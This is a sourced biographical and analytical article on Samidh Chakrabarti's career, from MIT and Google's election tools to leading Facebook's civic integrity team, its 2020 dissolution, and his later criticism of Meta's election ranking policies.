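# Samidh Chakrabarti: from civic integrity at Facebook to AI content classification at Stanford

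## Civic engagement: education and work before Facebook

Samidh Chakrabarti is an American product manager, someone who decides what a piece of software should do and steers the engineers and designers who build it. He led election products at Google, where he built tools to help people vote. He then founded and ran Facebook's civic integrity team, which tried to stop people from abusing the platform where voters argued. Later he took up a fellowship at Stanford, where he worked on written content rules and on getting AI systems to apply them. Much of the record of his early years consists of short biographies on conference and fellowship pages, which people in his position normally write or approve themselves, so it matters which facts other sources support.

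A platform is an online service, such as Facebook or YouTube, whose users supply most of its content. The company that runs it writes a content policy, which sets out what content it allows, limits or removes. Content moderation means deciding what may stay up and how widely to show it, and acting on those decisions. Most posts don't come close to breaking a rule, and ranking, the automatic ordering of posts in a feed, determines how many people see them. A company can also use ranking to moderate content, by leaving a post up but placing it so low that hardly anyone sees it.

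Civic engagement products help people vote, follow elections and reach their representatives. Civic integrity was Facebook's name for protecting elections and public debate on its platform from interference, abuse and other harms to society. Integrity Institute's *Samidh Chakrabarti*, a biography from his time as chair of that group's board, uses the phrase "societal-level harms". For example, a page that tells voters where to cast a ballot is an engagement product, while finding the fake accounts that spread a wrong election date is integrity work. The distinction was not always so clear in practice. mySociety's *Samidh Chakrabarti*, a speaker biography from his Facebook years, lists election protection as one part of "enhancing civic engagement".

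### MIT, Oxford and Cambridge

The strongest evidence on Chakrabarti's education is a report from the time he won a Marshall Scholarship, which the British government funds for Americans to study at British universities. In *Three MIT students win Marshall Scholarships*, MIT News reported that he had graduated the previous summer with a double major in brain and cognitive sciences and in electrical engineering and computer science. He earned both a bachelor's degree and a Master of Engineering in the latter. He had begun a Ph.D. in artificial intelligence and planned to interrupt it to study history of science at Oxford for two years. MIT's *Marshall Scholars* lists him under 2003.

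His master's thesis dealt with slow Internet connections in developing countries, and he tried out his methods during stays in Ghana and Kenya. A library record lists it as Chakrabarti (2002), *Low-bandwidth Web access with tandem proxies*. A proxy is a computer that fetches web pages on a browser's behalf. With one at each end of a slow line, the pair can compress the data passing between them or fetch a page before the user asks for it. This is probably the "predictive network optimization" that he lists, along with planetary robotics, as his work at the MIT AI Lab in his Stanford Cyber Policy Center biography, *Samidh Chakrabarti*. That biography is the only source for the robotics work, though it fits MIT News's report that, as a student, he led a national student organization for space exploration and did research on microgravity.

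Chakrabarti was already mixing engineering with policy. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) used statistics and simulation to argue that computer profiling of American air passengers did not work and therefore failed the constitutional test for searches. In his scholarship application he wrote, "Ultimately, I want to be a science policy adviser in government." The chair of MIT's scholarships committee expected him to enter public policy debates and perhaps politics.

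Exactly what he studied in Britain is less clear. The mySociety biography and a later one, Tech Policy Press' *Samidh Chakrabarti*, list graduate degrees in modern history from Oxford and public policy from Cambridge. According to the Stanford biography, he completed dissertations in history of science and technology policy. These accounts are easy to reconcile because the first two describe his degrees and the third describes his dissertations, and a student can write a dissertation on the history of science for a history degree. The plan that MIT News reported supports this reading for Oxford. For Cambridge, the only source is Chakrabarti himself. Neither university's label is backed by a degree record or a catalogued thesis, as the one for MIT is.

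Descriptions of Chakrabarti's MIT degree also differ slightly. One biography lists the field as computer science and others list it as artificial intelligence, while the thesis record lists the department of electrical engineering and computer science. He left a doctorate in artificial intelligence unfinished, and none of these biographies lists a Ph.D.

### McKinsey and Pluribo

The main source for Chakrabarti's first jobs is a 2017 speaker biography, Aspen Ideas' *Samidh Chakrabarti*. It describes his work at the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, where he advised large companies, mostly in technology, on strategy and operations. It also mentions work as a senior product manager, but does not make clear whether this was at McKinsey. It gives no dates for any of this work.

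Pluribo, the start-up he co-founded and ran as chief executive, is better documented. Nelson, in *Want to Know Which Electronics Suck?*, a short piece for *Discover* magazine, reported that it launched in June and quoted the other co-founder, Ken Reisman. The year was almost certainly 2008, since Bustos (2008) reviewed Pluribo on an e-commerce software vendor's blog on 9 September 2008. The information about Chakrabarti's role in the company comes from his own biography.

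The product was an add-on for the Firefox browser that condensed Amazon's customer reviews into a few sentences. As Bustos described it, the software first gathered reviews and picked out phrases that expressed an opinion, such as "easy to install". It then gave each feature of the product a numerical score if enough reviewers had mentioned it. Reviews that other customers had voted helpful counted for more, and the software dropped redundant and badly rated ones. Finally, it compared the scores with those of rival products and generated a summary in plain English. One summary included praise for a device's zoom and display and reservations about its battery life and size, and described it as decent for a buyer who did not mind those drawbacks.

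According to Nelson, the program needed only ten reviews to run. An early test version covered everything Amazon sold but applied attributes meant for electronics to every product, so it produced the line "Users love the interface" for a pair of socks. The program could find opinions in text but could not determine which attributes were relevant to a product. Someone had to specify those for each category, which is presumably why the public version covered only electronics.

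The Aspen biography mentions Pluribo directly after the claim that Chakrabarti worked in civic tech, meaning technology for public life, "before it even had such a name". The 2008 accounts describe Pluribo as a shopping aid that Reisman thought of extending to hotels, restaurants and books, which does not support calling it civic tech. Pluribo does share a technical problem with his later work, which is how to read more text than people can get through and turn it into a judgment. The company argued for automation much as platforms would later argue for automated moderation, promising less human bias and greater speed and scale.

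### Rapid Evaluation at X

According to his Stanford biography, which gives no start date, Chakrabarti spent "several years" at Google. The nearest known dates are Pluribo's launch in 2008 and his arrival at Facebook in 2015. He held at least two roles at Google, but their order is uncertain.

One of Chakrabarti's jobs was product manager for Rapid Evaluation at X, the laboratory that Google set up in 2010 for speculative projects, which it calls "moonshots". Astro Teller, who ran the lab, told Fortune (2014) that a moonshot needed a huge problem, a radical proposed solution, and some reason to think the solution might be possible. The Rapid Evaluation team tested proposed moonshots. Teller said it had about eight people with very broad knowledge, most of them comfortable building prototypes, under manager Rich DeVaul. They considered a great many ideas without taking any of them very seriously,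 and tried to rule each one out using as few resources as they could.

*The Moonshot Factory Operating Manual* (Teller, 2016) describes how the lab tested ideas. An investigator first got a few weeks and a few thousand dollars to identify an idea's biggest risks, and dozens of ideas were rejected at this stage. For each remaining idea, a couple of people spent a few months building prototypes of the hardest parts, and they also had to produce an economic analysis showing that it could survive as a large business. Only a handful of ideas passed. Another team at the lab made carbon-neutral fuel from seawater but dropped the project because it saw no way for the fuel's price to match gasoline within five to ten years. The team had agreed beforehand on the criteria for stopping.

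Chakrabarti's biography says he "helped to identify the company's next AI 'moonshot'" but doesn't name the project. Teller counted hundreds of ideas at X that lasted a few hours, dozens that lasted weeks and a handful that lasted months, so it is hard to tell how significant Chakrabarti's contribution was.

### Google's election products

His other role at Google was more relevant to his later work. The Aspen biography describes him as product lead for the company's civic engagement initiative, responsible for its politics and elections products worldwide. Google was working on election tools before the earliest sign of his involvement. *Greater access to voting information* (Murray and Bohnet, 2008) announced a search box that took a home address and returned the voter's polling place, and Google opened the underlying data to other websites and developers.

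In the United States, a voter's address determines their polling place and the contests on their ballot, but this information is spread across many state and local offices. Voters may have to work out which official websites they need and then consult several of them. A week before the 2012 presidential election, Google launched the Voter Information Tool, which let voters enter an address and see their polling place, early voting locations, and ballot information with links to the candidates' social media pages (Google, 2012).

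Google's 2012 tool helped only people who knew it existed. From October 2014, anyone in the United States who typed "how do I vote" or "register to vote" into Google's ordinary search box got an answer for their own state (Google *Politics and Elections Blog*, 2014). The answer covered registration, voting in person and voting by mail, and the Google app could send reminders. For someone who had left things late, the useful part was probably the registration deadline, since missing it can rule out voting.

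Google built different products abroad because voters there had different needs. For India's 2014 parliamentary election, it built "Know Your Candidates". Voters entered a postal code or zoomed in on a map to see their sitting member of parliament and the candidates in that constituency, along with each candidate's declared education, finances and social media accounts where available. Google got the data from Indian organizations that already collected it, including the Association for Democratic Reforms. A version for Brazil covered more than 20,000 candidates, and on election night Google added a live results map using data from the country's electoral court.

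It is uncertain how much of this Chakrabarti was responsible for. Other employees' names are on the announcements, and his title links him to the product line but not to any particular feature. He seems most likely to have worked on the 2014 products, because they came closest to his move to Facebook, but he may have been at X by then.

Worth's *Eric Hysen*, a profile of a program manager on Google's elections work, reports that the polling-place and ballot tools were used more than 23 million times in the 2012 American elections. Hysen had also managed similar launches for over 20 elections elsewhere, including Kenya's and Mexico's. Each use is a look-up, though, and one person can make several. The count also doesn't separate people who would have stayed at home from those who were going to vote anyway and wanted to check the address. It therefore shows that there was demand for the tools,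 but not whether they raised turnout. Google's work on election information has continued. In *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections*, Democracy Works described its work with Google to get official election information to voters in this year's midterms.

Google also studied the people such tools failed to engage. Between February and October 2014, its researchers interviewed and observed 101 people in six places across the United States and surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,058 people. The research was partly meant to guide the design of Google's own civic products. Google's *Politics and Elections Blog* (2015) published the results under the name "Interested Bystanders", its term for people who know about the political or community issues around them but do nothing about them. Google estimated that they made up 48.9% of American adults. That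 is a striking share, though the figure should be treated as "about half" because the researchers had settled on the category before looking for people who fit it.

In the interviews, many bystanders believed they had the most power locally, yet most participants reported voting only in national elections. They said that power came from having a voice, but they were reluctant to use their own, and many did not want to hear other people's. They associated politics with conflict and shame, and were drawn to community activities instead. When they did act, it was usually because they had relevant experience, something at stake, or the prospect of an emotional reward. These findings were a problem for a maker of voting tools, because better information about polling places would not address any of them. The researchers concluded that anyone who approached these people only at election time would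 never engage them, and that civic products should connect to the community and social activities that filled the rest of their year. A social network was an obvious place to try this, and in 2015 Chakrabarti moved to Facebook, the largest one. In 2017, Aspen Ideas listed him as Facebook's product manager for civic engagement.

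## Civic integrity: the team at Facebook, 2015 to 2020

Chakrabarti worked at Facebook for about six years, until 2021. His first job there was to build civic features like the ones he had worked on at Google. By 2018 he was also leading work to stop people from using Facebook to disrupt elections.

The civic integrity team seems to have grown out of Facebook's civic engagement group, with no clear founding date. Chakrabarti's titles changed more slowly than his work. In January 2018 he still signed himself product manager for civic engagement. A conference biography from June 2018 lists him as director of product management, with a job that included "efforts to protect the integrity of elections". On a press call that September, the host introduced him as director of elections and civic engagement, according to the transcript in Facebook's *Q&A on Upcoming US and Brazil Elections* (2018).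 The slides for *Preventing Abuse on Facebook During the 2018 US Midterm Elections*, a conference talk by Woodford, Lee and Chakrabarti (2019), still used the name "Facebook's Civic Engagement Team". By December 2020 the team was called Civic Integrity. In his report on its break-up, Heath, a reporter for *The Information*, wrote that Chakrabarti led the team and that it had roughly 300 people.

### From voting tools to election protection

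Chakrabarti (2018) described some of Facebook's civic features in a January post about social media and democracy on the company's website. One was Voting Plan, which let people preview their ballot and discuss it with friends during the 2016 American election. He wrote that it had raised people's knowledge of their ballot by over 6% on average. Another feature let people follow all their elected representatives with one click, and he wrote that it had doubled the number of connections between Americans and their government. He also credited Facebook's registration efforts with more than 2 million new registrations in 2016. These are company figures, and he didn't explain how Facebook arrived at them. The doubling is also a modest achievement if a "connection" is just a follow, since following a senator takes much less effort than writing to one.

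In the same post he conceded that in 2016 Facebook had been "far too slow to recognize how bad actors were abusing our platform". That October he described almost two years of work on security, including during elections, so the change of direction probably began soon after the 2016 vote. His group was well placed to do the work because it already ran Facebook's politics and elections products worldwide.

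Five former employees described the team's informal "civic oath" to TIME for its cover story *How Facebook forced a reckoning by shutting down the team* (2021). Members vowed to "serve the people's interest first, not Facebook's", and to understand the company's impact, keep people safe and defuse angry polarization. Chakrabarti regularly referred to the oath as a set of guiding principles. When TIME asked whether executives held the same values, a Facebook spokesperson replied that everyone there was committed to understanding the company's impact, keeping people safe and reducing polarization, but did not mention putting the people's interest before Facebook's.

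### Five harms and five remedies

In the January post, Chakrabarti listed five ways social media could damage democracy. Facebook published it alongside essays by three outside contributors. Harbath (2018), who ran the company's outreach to politicians, noted in her introduction that some of the contributors criticized Facebook directly.

| Harm | Chakrabarti's account of it | What Facebook was doing or planned |
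|---|---|---|
| Foreign interference | Over two years, some 80,000 posts from Russian operatives reached about 126 million Americans | Let anyone see the ads a Page is running; make election advertisers confirm their identity; keep a searchable archive of electoral ads |
| False news | Even a handful of deliberately misleading stories can be dangerous | Rank a story lower once outside fact-checkers label it false; make false news less profitable; give readers more context about sources |
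| Echo chambers | People seek out what confirms their beliefs and may dig in when they meet an opposing view | Test "Related Articles", which shows a range of perspectives on a story |
| Political harassment | Users and governments bully or threaten people for their views | Hire over 10,000 more people for safety and security |
| Unequal participation | Some groups, including women, take less part in political discussion, so politicians misread public opinion | Study the causes; build new privacy models into civic features |

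Advertising transparency was only a partial remedy, because it showed what a fake Page paid to promote but not who was behind its ordinary posts. Chakrabarti acknowledged that human rights groups also use Facebook, and that the wrong kind of disclosure could endanger activists in many countries.

He said that once fact-checkers had labelled a false news story, Facebook could reduce its future impressions, meaning the times it appeared on someone's screen, by 80%. This couldn't undo the impressions a story had already received. Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data scientist, told a British parliamentary committee that fact-checkers can't check everything, so they concentrate on what is popular, and by the time they label a story many people have already seen it. Hendrix (2021) transcribed her testimony in *Facebook whistleblower Sophie Zhang testifies to UK Parliament*. Facebook later partly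 addressed this problem by temporarily limiting posts that its software predicted might be false until a fact-checker could review them. Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity, listed this measure in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (Rosen, 2021).

Harassment had the weakest remedy. Chakrabarti called policing harassment worldwide "an open research problem" because machines had trouble with the cultural nuances of political intimidation, and he expected it to remain difficult even with the new staff. He worried most about unequal participation, which few of Facebook's critics were talking about. That concern is more about engagement than security, which suggests that he still saw the job as getting more people to take part.

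### Fake accounts and false voting information

Election protection involved two easily confused tasks, finding people who lied about who they were and finding posts that were false. Zhang told the committee that if someone used tens of thousands of fake accounts to spread the message "cats are adorable", Facebook would be right to remove the accounts. The message is harmless, but the accounts misrepresent how many people are behind it. In her experience, most misinformation came from real people who believed what they were posting, while fake accounts mostly spread otherwise unobjectionable material.

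Facebook called organized deception about identity "coordinated inauthentic behavior". It removed networks engaged in it for what the accounts did together, regardless of what they posted, so it had to look at relationships between accounts. In their 2019 talk, Woodford and colleagues presented new "graph modeling techniques" for this. A graph here is a map of connections, which may expose accounts that look ordinary individually but act together.

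Chakrabarti's group was one of several doing this work. Facebook also had threat intelligence staff, who investigated hostile operations, and a fake engagement team, which dealt mainly with spam. Nathaniel Gleicher, the security policy chief, announced the removals.

False claims about voting required a different method because the content itself broke the rules. Facebook prohibited posts that could keep people from voting, and the 2019 talk covered systems for countering them in real time. According to Rosen, the company removed more than 265,000 pieces of Facebook and Instagram content in the United States from March 2020 to Election Day for breaking its voter interference rules. The figure does not show how many people saw the posts before they were removed or how many similar posts Facebook missed.

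### The 2018 war room

A false claim about voting does most of its damage within a few hours, so it has to be dealt with quickly. In September 2018, ahead of elections in Brazil and the United States, Facebook opened a "war room" at its headquarters in Menlo Park, California. Chakrabarti described how it worked in *Fighting Election Interference in Real Time* (2018). Software tracked warning signs, such as a rise in spam or in reports of rule-breaking posts, and displayed them on dashboards. More than two dozen specialists, including engineers, data scientists, investigators and lawyers, sat together so they could investigate an alert, decide whether a post broke the rules and have it taken down without passing the case between offices. They had also rehearsed scenarios such as harassment and voter suppression.

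He gave two examples from the first round of Brazil's presidential election. A false post claimed that protests had delayed the vote from October 7 to October 8, and it began to go viral. Facebook removed it in under an hour and took down other versions within two hours. After the first results, the software detected a spike in hate speech, including posts that seemed designed to provoke violence against people from the country's northeast. Staff removed those posts within two hours of the alert.

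These responses were fast, but Facebook chose which cases to publicize, and Chakrabarti didn't report how many alerts the room handled or how long a typical one took. He told NBC Boston's parent network before the midterms that the company was "much more effective than we used to be", but outsiders couldn't check this because Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had declined to say how much foreign interference remained. Chakrabarti was the room's public face, but WAMC's *Facebook, Exploited By Influence Campaigns, Tries To Clamp Down With 'War Room'* (2018) identified Lexi Sturdy as its lead.

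### Myanmar

The team also worked on countries where online hatred could contribute to violence. The best-known is Myanmar, whose army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country in 2017. Heath placed Civic Integrity's employees at the center of contested decisions about Facebook's influence in "politically fragile countries like Myanmar". The public record contains much less about their work there than about the war room. In one known action, in February 2020, Facebook removed a network that originated in Myanmar and Vietnam and targeted people in Myanmar. But Gleicher (2020), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Russia, Iran, Vietnam and Myanmar*, announced the removal on behalf of security policy, so crediting Chakrabarti's team would be a guess.

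### The ranking changes of 2020

For the 2020 American election, Facebook prepared emergency "break the glass" measures in case problems grew faster than its normal systems could handle. One was to lower the threshold at which software removes posts on its own. The software estimates how likely each post is to break a rule, and normally it acts without staff review only when that likelihood is high. A lower threshold catches more violations before staff review them, but it also removes more harmless posts. Another measure limited the spread of live videos that seemed to concern the election.

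The best-documented measure changed how Facebook ranked news. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, reported that Facebook gave publishers a secret "news ecosystem quality" score, which was based on signals about the quality of their journalism and normally had little influence on what people saw. In the days after the vote, stories with false or misleading claims about discarded and miscounted ballots were among the most popular news on the site. Employees proposed giving the score more weight, and Zuckerberg agreed. CNN, NPR and *The New York Times* became more visible, and highly partisan pages on both sides, such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats, became less visible.

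Some employees asked to keep what they called the "nicer news feed". Rosen told reporters that Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent, and the company reversed this one in December, according to Deccan Herald's *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources*. Rosen later wrote in defense of the company that it had turned off some emergency measures gradually as warning signs such as user reports fell back to earlier levels, and had left many in place through Inauguration Day.

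No published figure isolates the effect of the news score. University College Dublin put the whole package at 63 changes, starting around the beginning of November. One re-analysis found that the package cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by around 24%, according to University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Other researchers tracked how posts spread during the same election and found that exposure to misinformation generally dropped when moderation was most intense, the Annenberg School for Communication reported. One of them, David Lazer, told Northeastern Global News that the measures had "pretty dramatic effects" but that Facebook had made so many changes that "we can't really say which one of them mattered".

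*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* describes an experiment in which researchers cut consenting users' exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% and found no measurable effect on a long list of outcomes. This is a serious challenge to the view that ranking changes protect elections by changing beliefs. But as University of Technology Sydney pointed out, the emergency measures had already cleaned up the comparison group's feed, and any source that Facebook's detection missed counted as trustworthy. The experiment also couldn't test whether fewer false stories make it harder for a small, committed group to organize.

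Facebook had a commercial reason not to keep a milder version of the calmer feed. Roose and colleagues described an experiment in which staff trained software to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and ranked those posts lower. It worked, but people opened Facebook less often. The staff then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable material in the feed but did not reduce usage, and Facebook approved it. A company spokesman said Facebook never made a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent.

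It isn't clear how much of this was Civic Integrity's doing. Its job was elections, so it very probably helped with the emergency planning, but Roose and colleagues attributed the proposal about news scores only to "a team of Facebook employees".

### Fake engagement in Honduras

Zhang's account of Honduras is the most detailed criticism of how Facebook handled political manipulation outside the United States. Time reported that 59,100 users liked posts by the country's president, Juan Orlando Hernández, over six weeks in June and July 2018, and that by Zhang's count more than 78% of those users were not real people. She traced the scheme to his staff. The likes from fake profiles and pages made him look more popular than he was and seemed to come from ordinary Hondurans and local organizations.

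She reported it inside the company. She told the British committee that Facebook took nine months to open an investigation and eleven and a half months to take the network down, and that the network returned immediately afterwards. Facebook announced the takedown in July 2019. Gleicher (2019), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Thailand, Russia, Ukraine and Honduras*, listed 181 accounts and 1,488 Pages and linked some of the activity to people who managed social media for the Honduran government. A Page is meant for a business, organization or public figure, and one account can run many of them. The operators had made theirs look like personal profiles, with false names and stock photographs.

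The delay overlapped with the war room's work in Brazil, where Facebook removed a false post in under an hour, showing that it could act quickly abroad when it chose to. Zhang attributed the difference to outside pressure. She said most investigations began with a complaint from a government, a campaign group or a reporter, who could go to the press if Facebook did nothing, but in Honduras nobody outside the company was complaining. She also suspected that politics played some part because the culprit was a president's office, but she thought the main reason was the staff time a takedown required.

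Ortutay (2021) reported in *Facebook whistleblower* that Facebook did not dispute Zhang's facts. The company said it fundamentally disagreed with her description of its priorities and that its specialized teams had taken down more than 150 networks, around half of them domestic operations in Latin America, the Middle East, North Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Those takedowns count against the idea that Facebook ignored these regions, but they don't explain the eleven and a half months. Zhang compared Facebook's answer to responding to a question about yesterday's dishes by saying how much one values clean dishes.

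It is unclear whether the case fell to Chakrabarti's team. Zhang was not on it. When the committee's chair described her job as civic protection, she said that she worked on fake engagement and looked for political cases in her spare time. She took Honduras to her managers, to threat intelligence, to "many integrity teams" and to Rosen himself. Everyone agreed that it was bad, she told Ortutay, but "people couldn't agree on whose job it was to deal with it". Civic Integrity may have been among the teams she approached, and a president's fake supporters certainly sound like its business, but she didn't name the team or Chakrabarti in either account. Facebook seems to have divided the work so that several teams could have taken on a case like this but none was responsible for it.

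### Disputes over politicians' posts

In his January 2018 post, Chakrabarti defended Facebook's policy of leaving up hateful posts by officials because they were newsworthy and citizens deserved to know about them, though he allowed that "reasonable people may disagree with this policy". Many of his colleagues did disagree in May 2020, when President Trump wrote during the Black Lives Matter protests that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Civil rights groups and lawmakers called the post a threat of violence. Zuckerberg said that it broke no rule and kept it up, and in June employees staged a virtual walkout. Zuckerberg made this decision, although Heath described Civic Integrity as central to decisions about Trump's posts.

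Other disputes concerned who could veto a new safeguard. Employees had built software to demote "hate bait", posts that stay within the rules but attract many hateful comments. According to two people who spoke to Roose and colleagues, Facebook restricted it to groups after its policy staff found that wider use would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen denied any political motive and pointed to a real weakness in the design: using it on pages could punish publishers for their followers' comments, and opponents could get a page demoted by spamming it with abuse.

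Much of what outsiders know about such arguments comes from Jeff Horwitz of *The Wall Street Journal*. His book *Broken Code* extends a 2021 series that drew on screenshots of more than 20,000 internal documents, according to Harvard Magazine (2024). Most came from Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on Chakrabarti's team. Integrity researchers wrote many of the documents, which therefore probably present the researchers' side more fully than the executives'.

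*Political Influence on Content Policy at Facebook*, an internal memo, complained that the communications and public policy teams often blocked changes that could harm powerful political actors, and proposed a firewall between content policy and other parts of the company. According to the memo, integrity directors had openly called for excluding those teams from decisions. Chakrabarti was a director, but so were others, and the remark does not show what he himself argued.

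## The independence of integrity teams: the break-up, his departure and his criticism of Meta

The arguments over Trump's posts and "hate bait" were partly about whether safety staff could prevail when other departments objected. Until late 2020, they included a large team with its own head that worked only on elections and civic harm. Facebook broke up that team a month after the American election.

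### The reorganization of December 2020

The memos went out on Wednesday, 2 December 2020. Heath, who reported on them for The Information, gave only the weekday. *What's worse than an insurrection?*, a list by the campaign group Accountable Tech of safeguards that Facebook had dropped, dates his story to Thursday, 3 December. The roughly 300 members of Civic Integrity would join teams in Central Integrity, a bigger organization under Guy Rosen. Heath wrote that Chakrabarti was expected to seek a new role when he returned from leave.

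His leave was not necessarily a protest. According to an account carried by Nieman Lab, many people were exhausted after months of work on the election and took leave or changed jobs. TIME mentioned his leave and the break-up in the same sentence but did not report that one caused the other.

Facebook disputed that it had disbanded the civic integrity team. Joe Osborne, a spokesman, told BuzzFeed News that month that the company still had people dedicated to elections and would extend the team's work to other areas. Rosen told TIME the following year, "We did not disband Civic Integrity." He said Facebook had merged it into a larger team so that methods developed for elections could also help with problems such as health. The company gave VICE News the same denial.

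Both sides agree that the staff moved and the unit ceased to exist, but they disagree about whether anything important was lost with it.

Frances Haugen told a Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021 that the dissolution of Facebook's Civic Integrity team was the moment she realized "we needed to get help from the outside". She said it felt like a betrayal of people who had sacrificed a great deal to keep the election safe. In the *60 Minutes* interview transcribed in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, she said the company was relieved that the election had passed without riots and reasoned that it could now do without the team. She was paraphrasing what she thought executives believed, and nobody has produced a memo that puts it that way.

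There is better evidence that the break-up mattered to her at the time. In a conversation with Jeff Horwitz of *The Wall Street Journal*, published by Tech Policy Press, she said she had contacted him on the day Facebook dissolved the team. Horwitz was well placed to correct her if she had the date wrong. Her account is good evidence of why she became a whistleblower, but much weaker evidence of how the reorganization affected Facebook.

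### Would a separate team have had more power?

The argument for a separate team is about incentives. Its head can take an objection to senior executives without first persuading a manager who is also responsible for growth, and its members can build careers on reducing harm even when that lowers usage. The civic oath made this priority explicit. According to TIME, many former members took the break-up to mean that Facebook no longer wanted to concentrate power in a team with those priorities. Former employees also said that management had grown tired of the team's criticisms, according to Nieman Lab.

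No executive has confirmed that motive, but saving money is not a convincing alternative, since Facebook's net income rose 58% in 2020, to $29 billion. Critics often mention the break-up alongside Meta's closure of its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. That team had about two dozen engineers, ethicists and others who looked for possible harms in new products. The comparison is poor because Fortune (2022) linked that closure to cost-cutting after profits shrank and the share price slumped.

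CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool that let outsiders see which posts were spreading, is a closer parallel. In April 2021 the company told its staff that it was breaking up their team. Brian Boland, the executive who had overseen CrowdTangle, told *The New York Times* that the tool fell out of favor after journalists and researchers used it to show how well pro-Trump commentators were doing, according to the passages that Accountable Tech collected. In both cases a group that kept raising awkward facts stopped being a separate team within about six months of the election. But two cases aren't many, and in both the claim about motive comes from people who had left or were unhappy.

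The company's argument deserves more credit than it usually gets. When safety has a separate team, other teams can hand it the problems they don't want to deal with, and they may not adopt what it develops. Osborne's version of the argument was that integrity "touches everything we do". The Honduras case, which no team clearly owned, gives this some support, and putting all the teams under one vice president should make it clearer who is responsible. But Sophie Zhang had taken that case to Rosen himself, and Facebook still took almost a year to act.

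Civic Integrity's power was also limited when it was separate. BuzzFeed News cited a report that Facebook's leadership had rejected a proposal from the integrity teams to limit the spread of false election claims by prominent accounts, including Trump's. A data scientist who had just quit after more than five years wrote that they had seen "a dozen proposals" to measure the quality of content in the feed weakened or killed, typically because they would have hurt conservative content more. The internal memo *Political Influences on Content Policy* contains a similar complaint about vetoes, but its opening matches the data scientist's words so closely that the same person probably wrote both, so the two are probably not independent evidence.

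Most of this must have happened before December 2020. A separate team could propose a safeguard and keep arguing for it, but other people made the decision. The reorganization therefore probably took away a group with the time and motive to bring back rejected ideas, more than it took away any formal power.

At least four people in important integrity jobs resigned within a few weeks that autumn, and BuzzFeed News obtained their farewell posts. They complained mostly about how leadership handled hate speech and American politics. Nick Inzucchi, a product designer on Civic Integrity, wrote "AI will not save us" and objected to a future in which "omniscient robots" owned by Zuckerberg oversee all human discourse. A departing data scientist who had worked on violence and incitement wanted Facebook to double its integrity staff. None of them gives the reorganization as a reason for leaving in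 the passages that BuzzFeed News printed, which makes the resignations weaker evidence that it drove people out.

That data scientist also praised part of the work, believing that dozens of interventions had helped keep down user reports of violence and incitement. These reports peaked at about 50,000 in the days after the election, compared with more than 125,000 on the worst day of the protests over George Floyd's killing. If the interventions did help, Facebook dispersed the election team just after one of its better performances, but the election and the protests also differed in many ways unrelated to Facebook.

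### January 6

Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol five weeks after the memos went out. A former member of the team told TIME that the dissolution had made it harder to respond. This person said that many people had left, that the remaining teams had "significantly less power to implement change", and that Facebook "did take its eye off the ball". The account is first-hand, but the source is anonymous and gave no example of a decision that would have gone differently.

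Facebook said that its protections continued after the unit was broken up. Fortune (2021) reported from leaked documents that the election war room stayed open until after the inauguration. According to MediaPost's *Facebook Calls Devastating '60 Minutes' Whistleblower Segment 'Misleading'*, the company also paused political advertising from Election Day until the inauguration, and said that the election measures it still needed were in place in February 2021. Rosen called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how Facebook had handled one item in a long list of measures, and put the responsibility on those who broke the law and those who incited them. He is right about who was guilty, but his answer doesn't address the possibility that Facebook missed a chance to make the riot smaller.

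Facebook's internal analysis of "Stop the Steal", the movement that claimed Trump had really won, points to a different failure. Facebook banned the original group in November, while Civic Integrity still existed, but did not deal with dozens of look-alikes, whose growth an internal report called "meteoric". According to Fortune, the analysts concluded that Facebook had at first focused on individual violations and so missed the harm the groups were doing together. Facebook already had methods for finding networks of fake accounts, but these groups consisted mostly of real people who meant what they said.

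If that diagnosis is correct, some of the damage came from a gap in Facebook's methods that existed before the break-up. An intact team might have noticed the gap sooner, or it might have kept making the same mistake. Too much changed in those weeks to tell which. Facebook was turning off some emergency measures, tired staff were leaving or on holiday, and a sitting president was telling his followers that the election had been stolen.

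### Leaving Facebook

Chakrabarti left the company in 2021. This matches his Stanford Cyber Policy Center biography, which says he spent six years at Facebook, if they are counted from 2015. None of his biographies gives a month or a reason for his departure. A reasonable guess is that he left because he had lost his team. Heath's report that he would be looking for a new role supports this guess but doesn't confirm it.

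Little is documented about his response to Haugen's disclosures that autumn. The either/view newsletter *Facebook Whistleblower’s Allegations* (2021) described him as her former boss and reported that he backed her call for change, but did not quote him. It is therefore unclear whether he agreed with her central charge, that Facebook put profit before safety, or only that the company needed outside pressure, and whether he had reforms of his own in mind. His support still carried some weight because he had run the team she described and could have disputed her account.

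### The 2022 midterms

Chakrabarti made a more specific criticism the next summer, when Meta, as Facebook's parent company was now called, published its plans for the American midterm elections. On 18 August 2022, he wrote on Twitter that the plans contained "no mention at all about any temporary ranking changes". He called this a big step backwards from 2020 and said such changes mattered "much more than any specific content moderation policy" in giving people a shared sense of reality.

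He probably reasoned that a content rule affects only posts that break it, and only once Facebook has found them, whereas a ranking change like the one after the 2020 vote can alter what millions of people see that day without anyone judging individual posts. If more of them see the same well-reported stories, they at least start from some of the same facts. The experiment in which a cleaner feed had no measurable effect on users is a reason to doubt this, although it didn't test an emergency change to everyone's feed at once.

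His criticism has two other weaknesses. Meta may have had temporary measures ready that its plan didn't mention, just as Facebook had kept its news quality score secret in 2020. The company could also point to lasting changes. Rosen had written in October 2021 that, starting in late 2019, Facebook phased out ranking models that favored political and social posts it expected people to reshare, and that this change was still in force. If the everyday feed promotes viral political posts less, there is less for an emergency measure to correct. This is the best answer the company had on record, but it is incomplete, because Facebook had begun that change before the 2020 election and still decided that it needed emergency measures.

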